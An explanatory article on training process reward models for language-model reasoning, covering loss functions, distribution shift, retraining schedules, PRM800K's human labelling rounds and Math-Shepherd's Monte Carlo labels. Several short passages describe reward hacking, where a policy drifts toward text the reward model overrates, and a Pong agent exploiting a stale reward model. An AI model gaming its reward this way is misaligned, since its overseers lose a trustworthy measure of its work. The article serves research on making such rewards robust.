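# Training process reward models online from verifier and human labels

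## Process reward models, their training loss and why they go out of date

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's solution, whereas older methods score only the final answer. Developers use PRMs to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions to a problem, or to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to make highly rewarded text more likely. PRMs are usually tested on mathematics because its answers are easy to check, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists applications to code, robotics and software agents.

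A PRM learns from solutions labelled by people or by an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning then changes the model whose solutions the PRM has to score, so a PRM that was accurate when training began may be unreliable by the end. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the PRM during training. It is harder to decide how often to do this, whose labels to use and how much to spend.

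### One problem, three steps

Take a small problem. Notebooks cost 3 dollars and pens cost 2. Maya buys 4 notebooks and 5 pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A language model writes:

1. The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The pens cost 5 × 2 = 10 dollars, so the total is 22 dollars.
3. The change is 50 − 22 = 38 dollars.

The right answer is 28. The *policy* is the language model that wrote these lines and that reinforcement learning will update. A *rollout* is one complete solution sampled from the policy. A *prefix* is the problem plus everything written so far, so the prefix after step 2 contains the question and the first two lines. A *verifier* judges the finished solution. Here it is a program that compares the solution's answer, 38, with 28. For code it is usually a test suite, and for proofs it may be a trained grader. An *outcome label* is the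 verifier's single mark for the whole rollout, which is 0 here, and a *step label* is a mark for one step.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from outcome labels and gives a finished solution one score, while a PRM gives a score after every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argues that the advantage of step labels comes mainly from failed solutions. An outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where it is. Answer matching also passes some solutions that contain wrong steps. If the policy had written 5 × 2 = 12, a total of 24, and then 50 − 24 = 28, the two errors would have cancelled and the rollout would have earned a 1.

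Labelling usually stops at the first error, because it is hard to define whether a step that builds on a false one is itself correct. A solution's labels are therefore 1, 1, …, 1 or 1, 1, …, 0, as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes. The labels for Maya's change are 1, 1, 0. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of steps, which avoids the difficulty because every extension of a prefix that contains an error also contains that error.

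### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

A step label can mean either that the step is correct (a correctness label) or that the policy is still likely to reach the right answer after that step (a value label). Value labels are based on the *prefix value*, which is the probability that a given policy, continuing from a given prefix, ends with a correct answer.

The correctness label and the prefix value often agree, but they can differ in either direction. If step 2 is changed to "the pens cost 5 × 2 = 12 dollars, so the total is 24", its correctness label is 0. A policy that tends to recheck its arithmetic might still correct the error and reach 28 in 6 of 8 continuations, which gives a prefix value of about 0.75. Conversely, a policy that is weak at subtraction might reach 28 from the *correct* step 2 in only 3 of 8 continuations, which gives an error-free step a value of about 0.375.

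*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) classes both cases as labelling errors (false positives and false negatives), which is right if the aim is to find mistakes. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and by that definition 0.75 is the right label for the slip. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness and call the rest value models, but in the literature "PRM" still covers both.

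A value model can be poor at locating errors and still good at choosing answers. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model once on human correctness labels and once on automatic value labels. They tested both versions on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The correctness-trained model averaged 57.5 and the value-trained model 25.3. Their accuracy was much closer when each picked one of 64 candidate solutions to competition problems: 47.2% for both with one policy, 59.4% against 54.4% with another, and 80.8% against 82.0% with a third.

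Some of the ProcessBench gap may be due to the data, since the two training sets contain different solutions. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways, a smaller gap remained. Training on correctness labels from a language-model judge gave a score of 46.5, and training on value labels gave 40.1.

### Binary cross-entropy

Whatever the labels mean, the usual training loss is the same. For each prefix the PRM computes a number *z*, the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns it into a prediction between 0 and 1:

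r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a label y, the binary cross-entropy loss is

L = −[ y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r) ]

The loss for a step is −ln r when y is 1 and −ln(1 − r) when y is 0. (The formulas in *Math-Shepherd* lack the leading minus sign, so minimising them as printed would train the model to predict the opposite of its labels.) Suppose the PRM gives the three steps of Maya's problem scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

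| Step | Label y | Prediction r | Loss | Gradient r − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 |
| 5 × 2 = 10, total 22 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.223 | −0.2 |
| 50 − 22 = 38 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.357 | +0.3 |

The losses sum to 0.685, an average of 0.228 per step; some papers train on the sum and others on the average. The last column is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. The derivative of L with respect to r is (r − y) / (r(1 − r)), and the derivative of r with respect to z is r(1 − r). Their product is r − y, the prediction minus the label. Training moves against the gradient, so training on this solution raises the logits of steps 1 and 2 a little and lowers that of step 3 somewhat more.

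The same formula applies to outcome labels. An ORM that gives the whole rollout 0.3 has a loss of 0.357 if the label is 0. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the outcome label at every token (a word or piece of a word). At test time they used only the prediction at the last token. For Maya's problem, this training also labels the two correct steps 0. At predictions of 0.9 and 0.8, their losses would be 2.303 and 1.609, and the gradient would lower both scores sharply.

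This is misleading for a single rollout, but it averages out over many. The expected gradient is r minus the mean label, which is zero when r equals the share of rollouts through that prefix that succeed. Binary cross-entropy on only right-or-wrong outcomes therefore moves a prefix's score towards its prefix value under the policy that generated the rollouts.

The label can also be a fraction, called a *soft label*, which is normally the share of sampled continuations that end correctly. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of three successes in five, which makes y = 0.6. The gradient is still r − y, so it is zero at r = 0.6, but the loss there is 0.673. A PRM can therefore match its soft labels exactly and still have a sizeable loss.

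Soft labels are also noisy. If the true prefix value is 0.6, the share of successes in five tries has a standard deviation of about 0.22. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that the standard loss treats this rough estimate as the true value. They instead train the model to predict the count, K successes out of N, along with a measure of its own confidence. Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction the PRM should learn. This objection applies to soft labels used as a stand-in for correctness, but not to those used as estimates of prefix value.

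### Turning step scores into one score

A PRM scores each step, so comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. The common rules are to take the last step's score, the minimum, or the product. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the last score and the minimum are both 0.3, and the product is 0.216.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for that reason. It slightly penalizes long solutions. For example, ten steps scored 0.95 give a product of 0.599, while three steps scored 0.85 give 0.614. In their tests, using the product instead of the minimum step score made little difference, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

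When the scores are prefix values, the last score already takes account of everything before it. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95 could describe a policy that made a mistake and then corrected it. The solution is now very probably correct, but the product of the scores is 0.171 and the minimum is 0.2. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for several PRMs with value labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs with correctness labels.

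### Step scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on language-model training, Lambert reduces the update to a product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to shift the policy's parameters to make a piece of text more likely, and the second is a number for how good that text was. The update makes the text more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

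The number is usually an *advantage*, which measures how much better a piece of text did than average. If training used raw rewards between 0 and 1 instead, it would reinforce everything the policy wrote, including mistakes, just to different degrees.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes the average over a group of rollouts for the same question. With a PRM, it pools every step score in the group, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A token's advantage is then the sum of these adjusted scores from its step to the end. If Maya's failed rollout (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) is grouped with one that ends in 28 and scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the mean is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.219. The failed rollout's steps get advantages of −1.48, −2.05 and −2.17, and the successful one's get 1.48, 0.91 and 0.80. The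 false subtraction gets the lowest advantage, but the correct steps before it also get negative advantages because their sums include its score.

Everything here depends on the scores. Had the PRM given the false subtraction 0.95, the update would have reinforced 38 and 28 alike.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift*, or domain shift, is the difference between the solutions a PRM was trained on and those it now has to score. It has two sources during reinforcement learning. First, the policy starts to write new kinds of solution. For example, it might do Maya's whole sum in one line, or write a wrong total and then retract it, and the PRM's training data may contain no examples of either. Second, the prefix value changes when the policy changes, even if the text of the prefix stays the same.

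Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error of a PRM as a sum that matches this division. Let r(c) be the score of prefix c, and let q_old(c) and q_new(c) be its value under the policy behind the training labels and under the policy now in use:

r(c) − q_new(c) = [r(c) − q_old(c)] + [q_old(c) − q_new(c)]

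The first bracket is the PRM's error in estimating the value it was trained to predict, which grows on text unlike its training data. The second is the change in the true value. For the policy that is weak at subtraction, the value after step 2 is 0.375 and the PRM scores the prefix 0.40, so its error is 0.025. If training then teaches the policy to subtract and the value rises to 0.95, the same score is 0.55 too low, though neither the prefix nor the PRM has changed.

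Qiao and colleagues measured both effects on mathematics problems with images. Their PRM's errors centred on zero for problems like those in its training data, but were much larger on a geometry collection held out of training. When they switched to a weaker policy and estimated its values from 16 continuations per prefix, the PRM's scores were systematically too high. These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning, because the experiments concern answer selection. The PRM's unfamiliar inputs were new problems, whereas reinforcement learning often produces new solutions to old ones. The bias should also run in the opposite direction, since a policy normally gets stronger during training. An old PRM would then give scores that are too low to prefixes that the policy can now finish.

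A value label can go out of date when the policy changes, but a correctness label stays true, because whether 5 × 2 = 10 does not depend on which policy continues the solution. PRMs trained on either kind of label still face unfamiliar solutions. The risk is greater than random error, because training pushes the policy toward text that the PRM overrates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) names drift away from the PRM's training data as one cause of *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

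### Fixed, round-by-round and online updating

With *fixed* updating, the PRM does not change during reinforcement learning. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a fixed PRM, as does *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which uses an external PRM and trains no reward model alongside the policy. This approach requires the fewest resources and may be enough if the policy does not change much.

*Round-by-round* updating retrains the PRM between stages of policy training. In the iterative version of its algorithm, *DeepSeekMath* builds a new training set from the current policy's rollouts, continues training the reward model on it with 10% of older data mixed in, and then resumes training the policy. Performance rose on two benchmarks over two rounds, mostly in the first. The experiment does not isolate the effect of updating the reward model, because each round also trained the policy further and reset the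 reference model that limits how far the policy may stray. *DeepSeekMath* took its labelling method from *Math-Shepherd*, so its labels are value labels, and those in the older data describe earlier policies rather than the current one.

*Online* updating retrains the PRM during reinforcement learning, on rollouts from the current policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to a model that scores written critiques, and gives distribution shift as the reason. At each iteration, the method updates the scoring model on one part of the data before using it to score the rest, so the scores come from a model already adjusted to the policy's latest output. This schedule follows the policy most closely, but it needs labels as fast as the policy generates rollouts, and frequent updates can do damage. In one test in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), naive online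 updating lowered the reward model's accuracy towards chance and produced a worse policy than a frozen reward model did.

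## PRM800K: step labels from people, collected in rounds

People supplied fresh labels to reward models during training well before anyone tried this on written reasoning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, so contractors judged the agent's newer behaviour as training went on.

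### When the labels stop early

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which every comparison came from the beginning of training. A program replaced the contractors and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so human error cannot explain the result. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same events. An untrained player probably misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the early clips would contain plenty of evidence about losing points and little about winning them.

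Their full method collected labels throughout training, but not at a constant rate. On the Atari games, it began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames of play. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that the many old comparisons would not outweigh the new ones.

### Marking the first mistake in school arithmetic

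A contractor needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, but judging a piece of reasoning takes longer, and fewer people can do it well. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) recruited people to label solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like Maya's. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers threw out the work of four of those 21 because their labels agreed too rarely with other people's.

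Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution. They marked the first step that was false or that the policy would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps got a 1, and the marked step and all later steps got a 0. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. All the solutions came from one version of the policy, trained to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, and were for problems where its most common answer was wrong.

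Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that end in a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution human raters judged to contain a false step. In each row below, a 70-billion-parameter policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected the one to submit.

| How the policy learned | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
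|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
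| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, outcome feedback and process feedback led to nearly the same final-answer error, but the policy with outcome feedback reached far more of its right answers through faulty reasoning. The process feedback in that comparison was worked solutions to imitate, not step labels. Step labels added little, as replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered the imitating policy's trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%. That drop is much smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings, since the ORM's trace error is 0.6% if both raters must find a mistake and 8.3% if one is enough.

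The ORM did so well because it had effectively learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

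Their evidence on retraining is more limited, and it leans against the Pong result. The researchers used *expert iteration*, a form of reinforcement learning that samples many candidates, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest and trains the policy to imitate them. For policies that started from a prompt with five worked examples, they retrained the reward model after every iteration, but it was an ORM labelled by answer matching. For policies that started from imitation, including the only one trained against the PRM, they kept the reward model fixed because retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. These policies probably couldn't drift far, because training ran for only five iterations and each iteration started again from the same imitation-trained model.

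### Three labels for a step

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 80 times as many step labels, on harder problems from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics. One fixed language model, which they call the generator, wrote all the solutions. They fine-tuned it from the base version of GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. They deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so the PRM's scores never changed it.

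Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and brings the solution closer. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress. Every other step is negative. If a solution to Maya's problem began with the line "Maya pays with 50 dollars", that step would be neutral. The step that works out the cost of the pens would be positive, and 50 − 22 = 38 would be negative. Labellers also used the neutral label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, which let the researchers put off deciding how to treat them. The researchers later counted neutral steps as positive. Counting them as negative instead lowered the share of test problems solved by less than one percentage point.

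The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. They stopped at the first negative step, partly to save money. Without an answer key, a person can only judge a whole solution by looking for its first mistake, so labelling the steps up to that point takes about as much work as labelling the whole solution right or wrong. Stopping there also makes the comparison with outcome labels simpler, because the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

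### Ten rounds of convincing wrong answers

The first phase of collection was slow. Labellers judged several alternative continuations at every step and could write their own if all were bad. They spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions. This phase supplied about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. In the second phase, they judged complete solutions in ten rounds. For each round, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the current PRM scored the solutions. Labellers received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers. Before the next round, the researchers retrained the PRM on all the latest data.

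Lightman and colleagues call the selected solutions *convincing wrong answers*. Suppose the generator writes two solutions to Maya's problem that both end in the wrong answer, 38. The PRM scores the steps of the first at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the steps of the second at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The products are 0.216 and 0.684, so the labellers get the second solution. Its wrong answer shows that at least one step is bad, and its high score shows that the PRM missed the mistake. Labelling the first would mostly confirm what the PRM already predicts.

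This selection reduced the share of labelled solutions that ended correctly from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. However, 74.1% of the steps labelled in the second phase were still correct, because a flawed solution can contain many sound steps before its first error.

To join the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers also inserted test questions at random during the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. The raw collection holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. PRM800K is named for the filtered set, which leaves out the test questions and the steps that labellers could not complete, and has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

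Collecting labels in rounds kept them up to date with the PRM's current mistakes. Once the PRM learns to reject one kind of error, solutions containing that error fall in the ranking and solutions with other errors take their place. Reinforcement learning also favours text that the PRM overrates, but it changes the model that writes the text as well. PRM800K's generator stayed the same throughout, so the labels did not have to keep up with a changing policy.

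### Choosing one solution from 1,860

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks its answer. They had used 4,500 of MATH's test problems for training data, so they tested on the other 500. With N at 1,860, the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. A majority vote, which needs no reward model, reached 69.6%.

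The PRM's lead widened as N grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM overrates. The PRM did not decline. This is encouraging because searching a larger pool puts some of the same pressure on a reward model as reinforcement learning does, but the generator had not been trained against the PRM. The experiment shows that human step labels collected on the PRM's latest mistakes help select solutions, but it did not test the PRM as a reward for training.

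A test on 234 questions from recent exams has the same limit, because it used the same generator on new problems. With 100 candidates per question, the PRM chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, the ORM for 63.8% and a majority vote for 61.3%.

The ORM and PRM also had different training data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many solutions as the PRM, rather than from PRM800K, whose surplus of wrong answers would have skewed it. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues replaced human labellers with the large PRM and trained much smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. These models learned from the large PRM's step labels, its outcome labels, or outcome labels from answer matching. Step labels did best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. The results also suggest that a small number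 of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is how Lightman and colleagues explain the small differences that Uesato and colleagues found.

### How much the selection helped

Collecting a second human dataset without the selection strategy would have cost too much, so the large PRM again supplied the labels in place of people. A small PRM, the selector, was trained on one solution per problem and then scored 1,000 solutions per problem. In each new training set, 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of those that remained, right or wrong. From how fast accuracy rose with the number of labelled solutions, Lightman and colleagues estimate that this *active learning* was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

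The gain seemed to shrink in the largest set, which took 200 of the 1,000 available solutions and so left less to choose from. The factor might also be different with people. The large PRM has blind spots of its own, and the convincing wrong answers most likely to expose them are the ones it would mislabel. (ActPRM, a later active-learning method, selects the steps about which its model is uncertain.)

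The selector stayed fixed in that experiment. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining it repeatedly on all the labels gathered so far, as they had done with the PRM between the human rounds. The process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from the fixed selector. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but wrote that they had "no concrete evidence" for it. The human rounds provide none either, because nobody collected a comparison set with a fixed PRM. The factor of 2.6 is therefore evidence for choosing carefully what to label, but not for any particular retraining schedule.

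### PRM800K in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now of historical interest, since they measure how well a reward model could sift GPT-4's output. The dataset is still used, often as the standard for human labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on about 264,000 samples from it and reached an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, 10 points more than with the better of their two automatic labelling methods. The solutions differed as well as the labels, so human labelling may not explain the whole gap. Large numbers of labels may matter less for newer designs. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a PRM that writes out its checks before giving a verdict, trained on as few as 8,000 step labels, beat conventional PRMs trained on orders of magnitude more.

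Other researchers use PRM800K as test material. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses 150 questions from its test split, with 1,152 labelled steps, 11.2% of which contain errors. PRMBench, a benchmark for PRMs, is built from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison. Some projects use the problems or solutions without the labels. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) starts from the problems to generate new data, and Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train on the solutions in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

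*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well PRM800K's labels carry over to harder mathematics. It compares them with 152,005 step labels on written proofs, made without human annotators. A language model wrote each proof step both in prose and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and Lean's verdict on the formal step became the label for the prose. *LeanPRM* then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset, for the same number of updates.

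On ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, the model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 83.0. The model trained on Lean's labels scored 74.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.3. But the Lean-trained model scored higher on the other four benchmarks. It led by 9.4 points at grading proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by 4.1 points even on PRMBench, where training on PRM800K should have been an advantage.

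It was also little help in choosing between Olympiad proofs. From 16 attempts at a problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though human graders had passed only about 30%. The model trained on Lean's labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, a modest gain. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cannot tell how much of that model's advantage comes from the labels and how much from training on proofs instead of short solutions.

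## Math-Shepherd: step labels estimated from final answers

*Monte Carlo labelling* produces step labels without human annotators. It needs only problems with known answers and a language model (the *completer*) that can finish a partly written solution. Wang and colleagues used it in 2023 to train Math-Shepherd, and many later projects copied their method.

### Eight continuations per step

The procedure cuts a solution after its first step, and the completer writes several continuations from there. A program compares each continuation's final answer with the known one. The step's *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its *hard label* is 1 if any continuation does and 0 if none does. The procedure then repeats this for each later step.

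With eight continuations per step, Maya's solution might get these labels:

| Cut after | Continuations that reach 28 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 × 2 = 10, total 22 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50 − 22 = 38 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

One continuation of step 3 happens to recheck the subtraction, and that is enough to give the false step a hard label of 1.

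Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the prefix value. If the true value is *p*, the standard deviation of the share of successes is √(p(1 − p)/8), which is 0.15 for a value of 0.75. Such a prefix has an 11% chance of getting four or fewer successes, and therefore a soft label of 0.5 or lower. Six successes out of eight give a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.93 for the true value. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many continuations.

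More continuations do not always improve hard labels. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer from a certain wrong step 10% of the time. The chance that the step wrongly gets a 1 is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Extra sampling does help with correct steps. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 20% of the time, the chance that the step wrongly gets a 0 falls from 41% with four continuations to 17% with eight and 3% with sixteen.

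### Results from 2023

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LLemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, generated eight continuations from each step. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained the PRM on the hard labels with a cross-entropy loss. Soft labels worked about as well, but hard labels were compatible with ordinary language-model training code, using one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

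The first test was reranking. DeepSeek-67B wrote 256 solutions per problem, and the PRM chose the one whose lowest step score was highest. Its choice was correct on 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of a 500-problem MATH sample. An ORM reached 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting reached 88.2% and 45.4%. A PRM trained on the automatic labels also beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels at reranking MATH solutions from LLaMA2-70B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large as PRM800K, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which writes differently from the open models they tested.

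The second test was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The PRM gave a reward after every step, while the ORM gave one at the end.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| The same, then imitation of its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| The same, then PPO with the ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
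| The same, then PPO with Math-Shepherd | 84.1% | 33.0% |

These scores are far out of date. By January 2025, another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had scored 87.1% on MATH with a majority vote over just eight solutions per problem.

A smaller result from the same experiments is more relevant to retraining. Before PPO, using Math-Shepherd to select among Mistral-7B's solutions to the MATH sample beat majority voting by 2.2 percentage points. After PPO it trailed by 1.2 points, and on GSM8K its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy, and they left repeated rounds of training to future work. The ORM also went from 1.3 points ahead of majority voting on MATH to 1.0 behind, even though this policy had never trained against it. At least part of the decline therefore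 probably came from the policy improving beyond what the reward models could judge well, rather than from it learning to exploit the PRM. This evidence is weak, because Math-Shepherd's 1.2-point deficit on MATH amounts to six problems.

### Rescued steps and weak completers

When Monte Carlo labels are used to judge whether a step is correct, a wrong step becomes a false positive if the completer still reaches the right answer, and a correct step becomes a false negative if the completer fails to reach it. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Hard labels from LLaMA2-70B, using four continuations per step, agreed with 86% of theirs. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attribute to false positives. On the harder problems of PRM800K's test set, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that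 hard labels matched the human ones 61% to 67% of the time. Larger completers did not help. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

A PRM trained on such labels can inherit both faults. In examples from the same paper, it gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime (481 is 13 × 37) and 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3. As a remedy, a second language model reads the successful continuations, and any that explicitly corrects the step counts as a failure for that step. This raised the PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. Several rounds of replacing labels that strongly disagreed with the PRM's own predictions raised it further to 57.4. The experiments cover answer selection but not reinforcement learning.

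Whether Monte Carlo labels place the first error too early or too late depends on the completer's ability. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with the human marks in ProcessBench. On questions the completer usually got wrong, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct prefixes. A strong completer working on easy questions tended to place the error too late, because it recovered from the first mistake and failed only after further mistakes. *SCAN* therefore divides each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. A weak completer that succeeds in 40% of attempts at the whole question and 30% of attempts from the prefix then gives the same label, 0.75, as a strong one with rates of 80% and 60%.

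That correction makes labels from different completers more comparable, but a Monte Carlo label is still an estimate for one particular model. In Math-Shepherd's reinforcement learning, that model was LLemma-7B, while the policies were Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. The labels were therefore not estimates for either policy even at the start, and each update could widen the gap between completer and policy. This gap is the second bracket in the equation from Qiao and colleagues, and more sampling from the old completer can't shrink it.

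There is a theoretical argument that the labels need not age. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a policy for moving away from a reference model, with a coefficient 1/η. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, show that the ideal policy under that penalty can be written in terms of the reference model. Continuations from the reference model are then enough to compute the step reward, provided that an exponential average replaces the plain share:

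r = (1/η) ln( mean of e^(η × outcome) )

Six successes in eight continuations give a label of 0.75 as a plain share, 0.88 with η = 2 and 0.97 with η = 10. The formula gives successes more weight because a trained policy will produce them more often. If the updated policy writes the continuations instead, the average has to shift gradually from this optimistic form to a pessimistic one. In best-of-N selection, PRMs trained on the new labels scored about 1 point higher on GSM8K and 2 to 3 points higher on MATH than existing PRMs. The argument determines what the PRM should learn, but a PRM can still misjudge solutions unlike those it has seen.

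### Sampling, a judge or people

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, first tried Monte Carlo labels and found the results disappointing. They then compared three sources of step labels: Monte Carlo estimates from eight continuations per step, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models; direct judgments of each step by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; and human labels from PRM800K. They tested each resulting PRM on choosing among eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks and on locating errors in ProcessBench.

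| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and no PRM in the table beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Still, Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal, which is that best-of-8 counts any right answer as a success, even one reached through false steps. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions with correct final answers and found wrong steps in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of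 Olympiad-level problems. A PRM that correctly marks these solutions down can lose accuracy on best-of-8. On ProcessBench's examples with right answers but wrong steps, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K did so 38.2% of the time.

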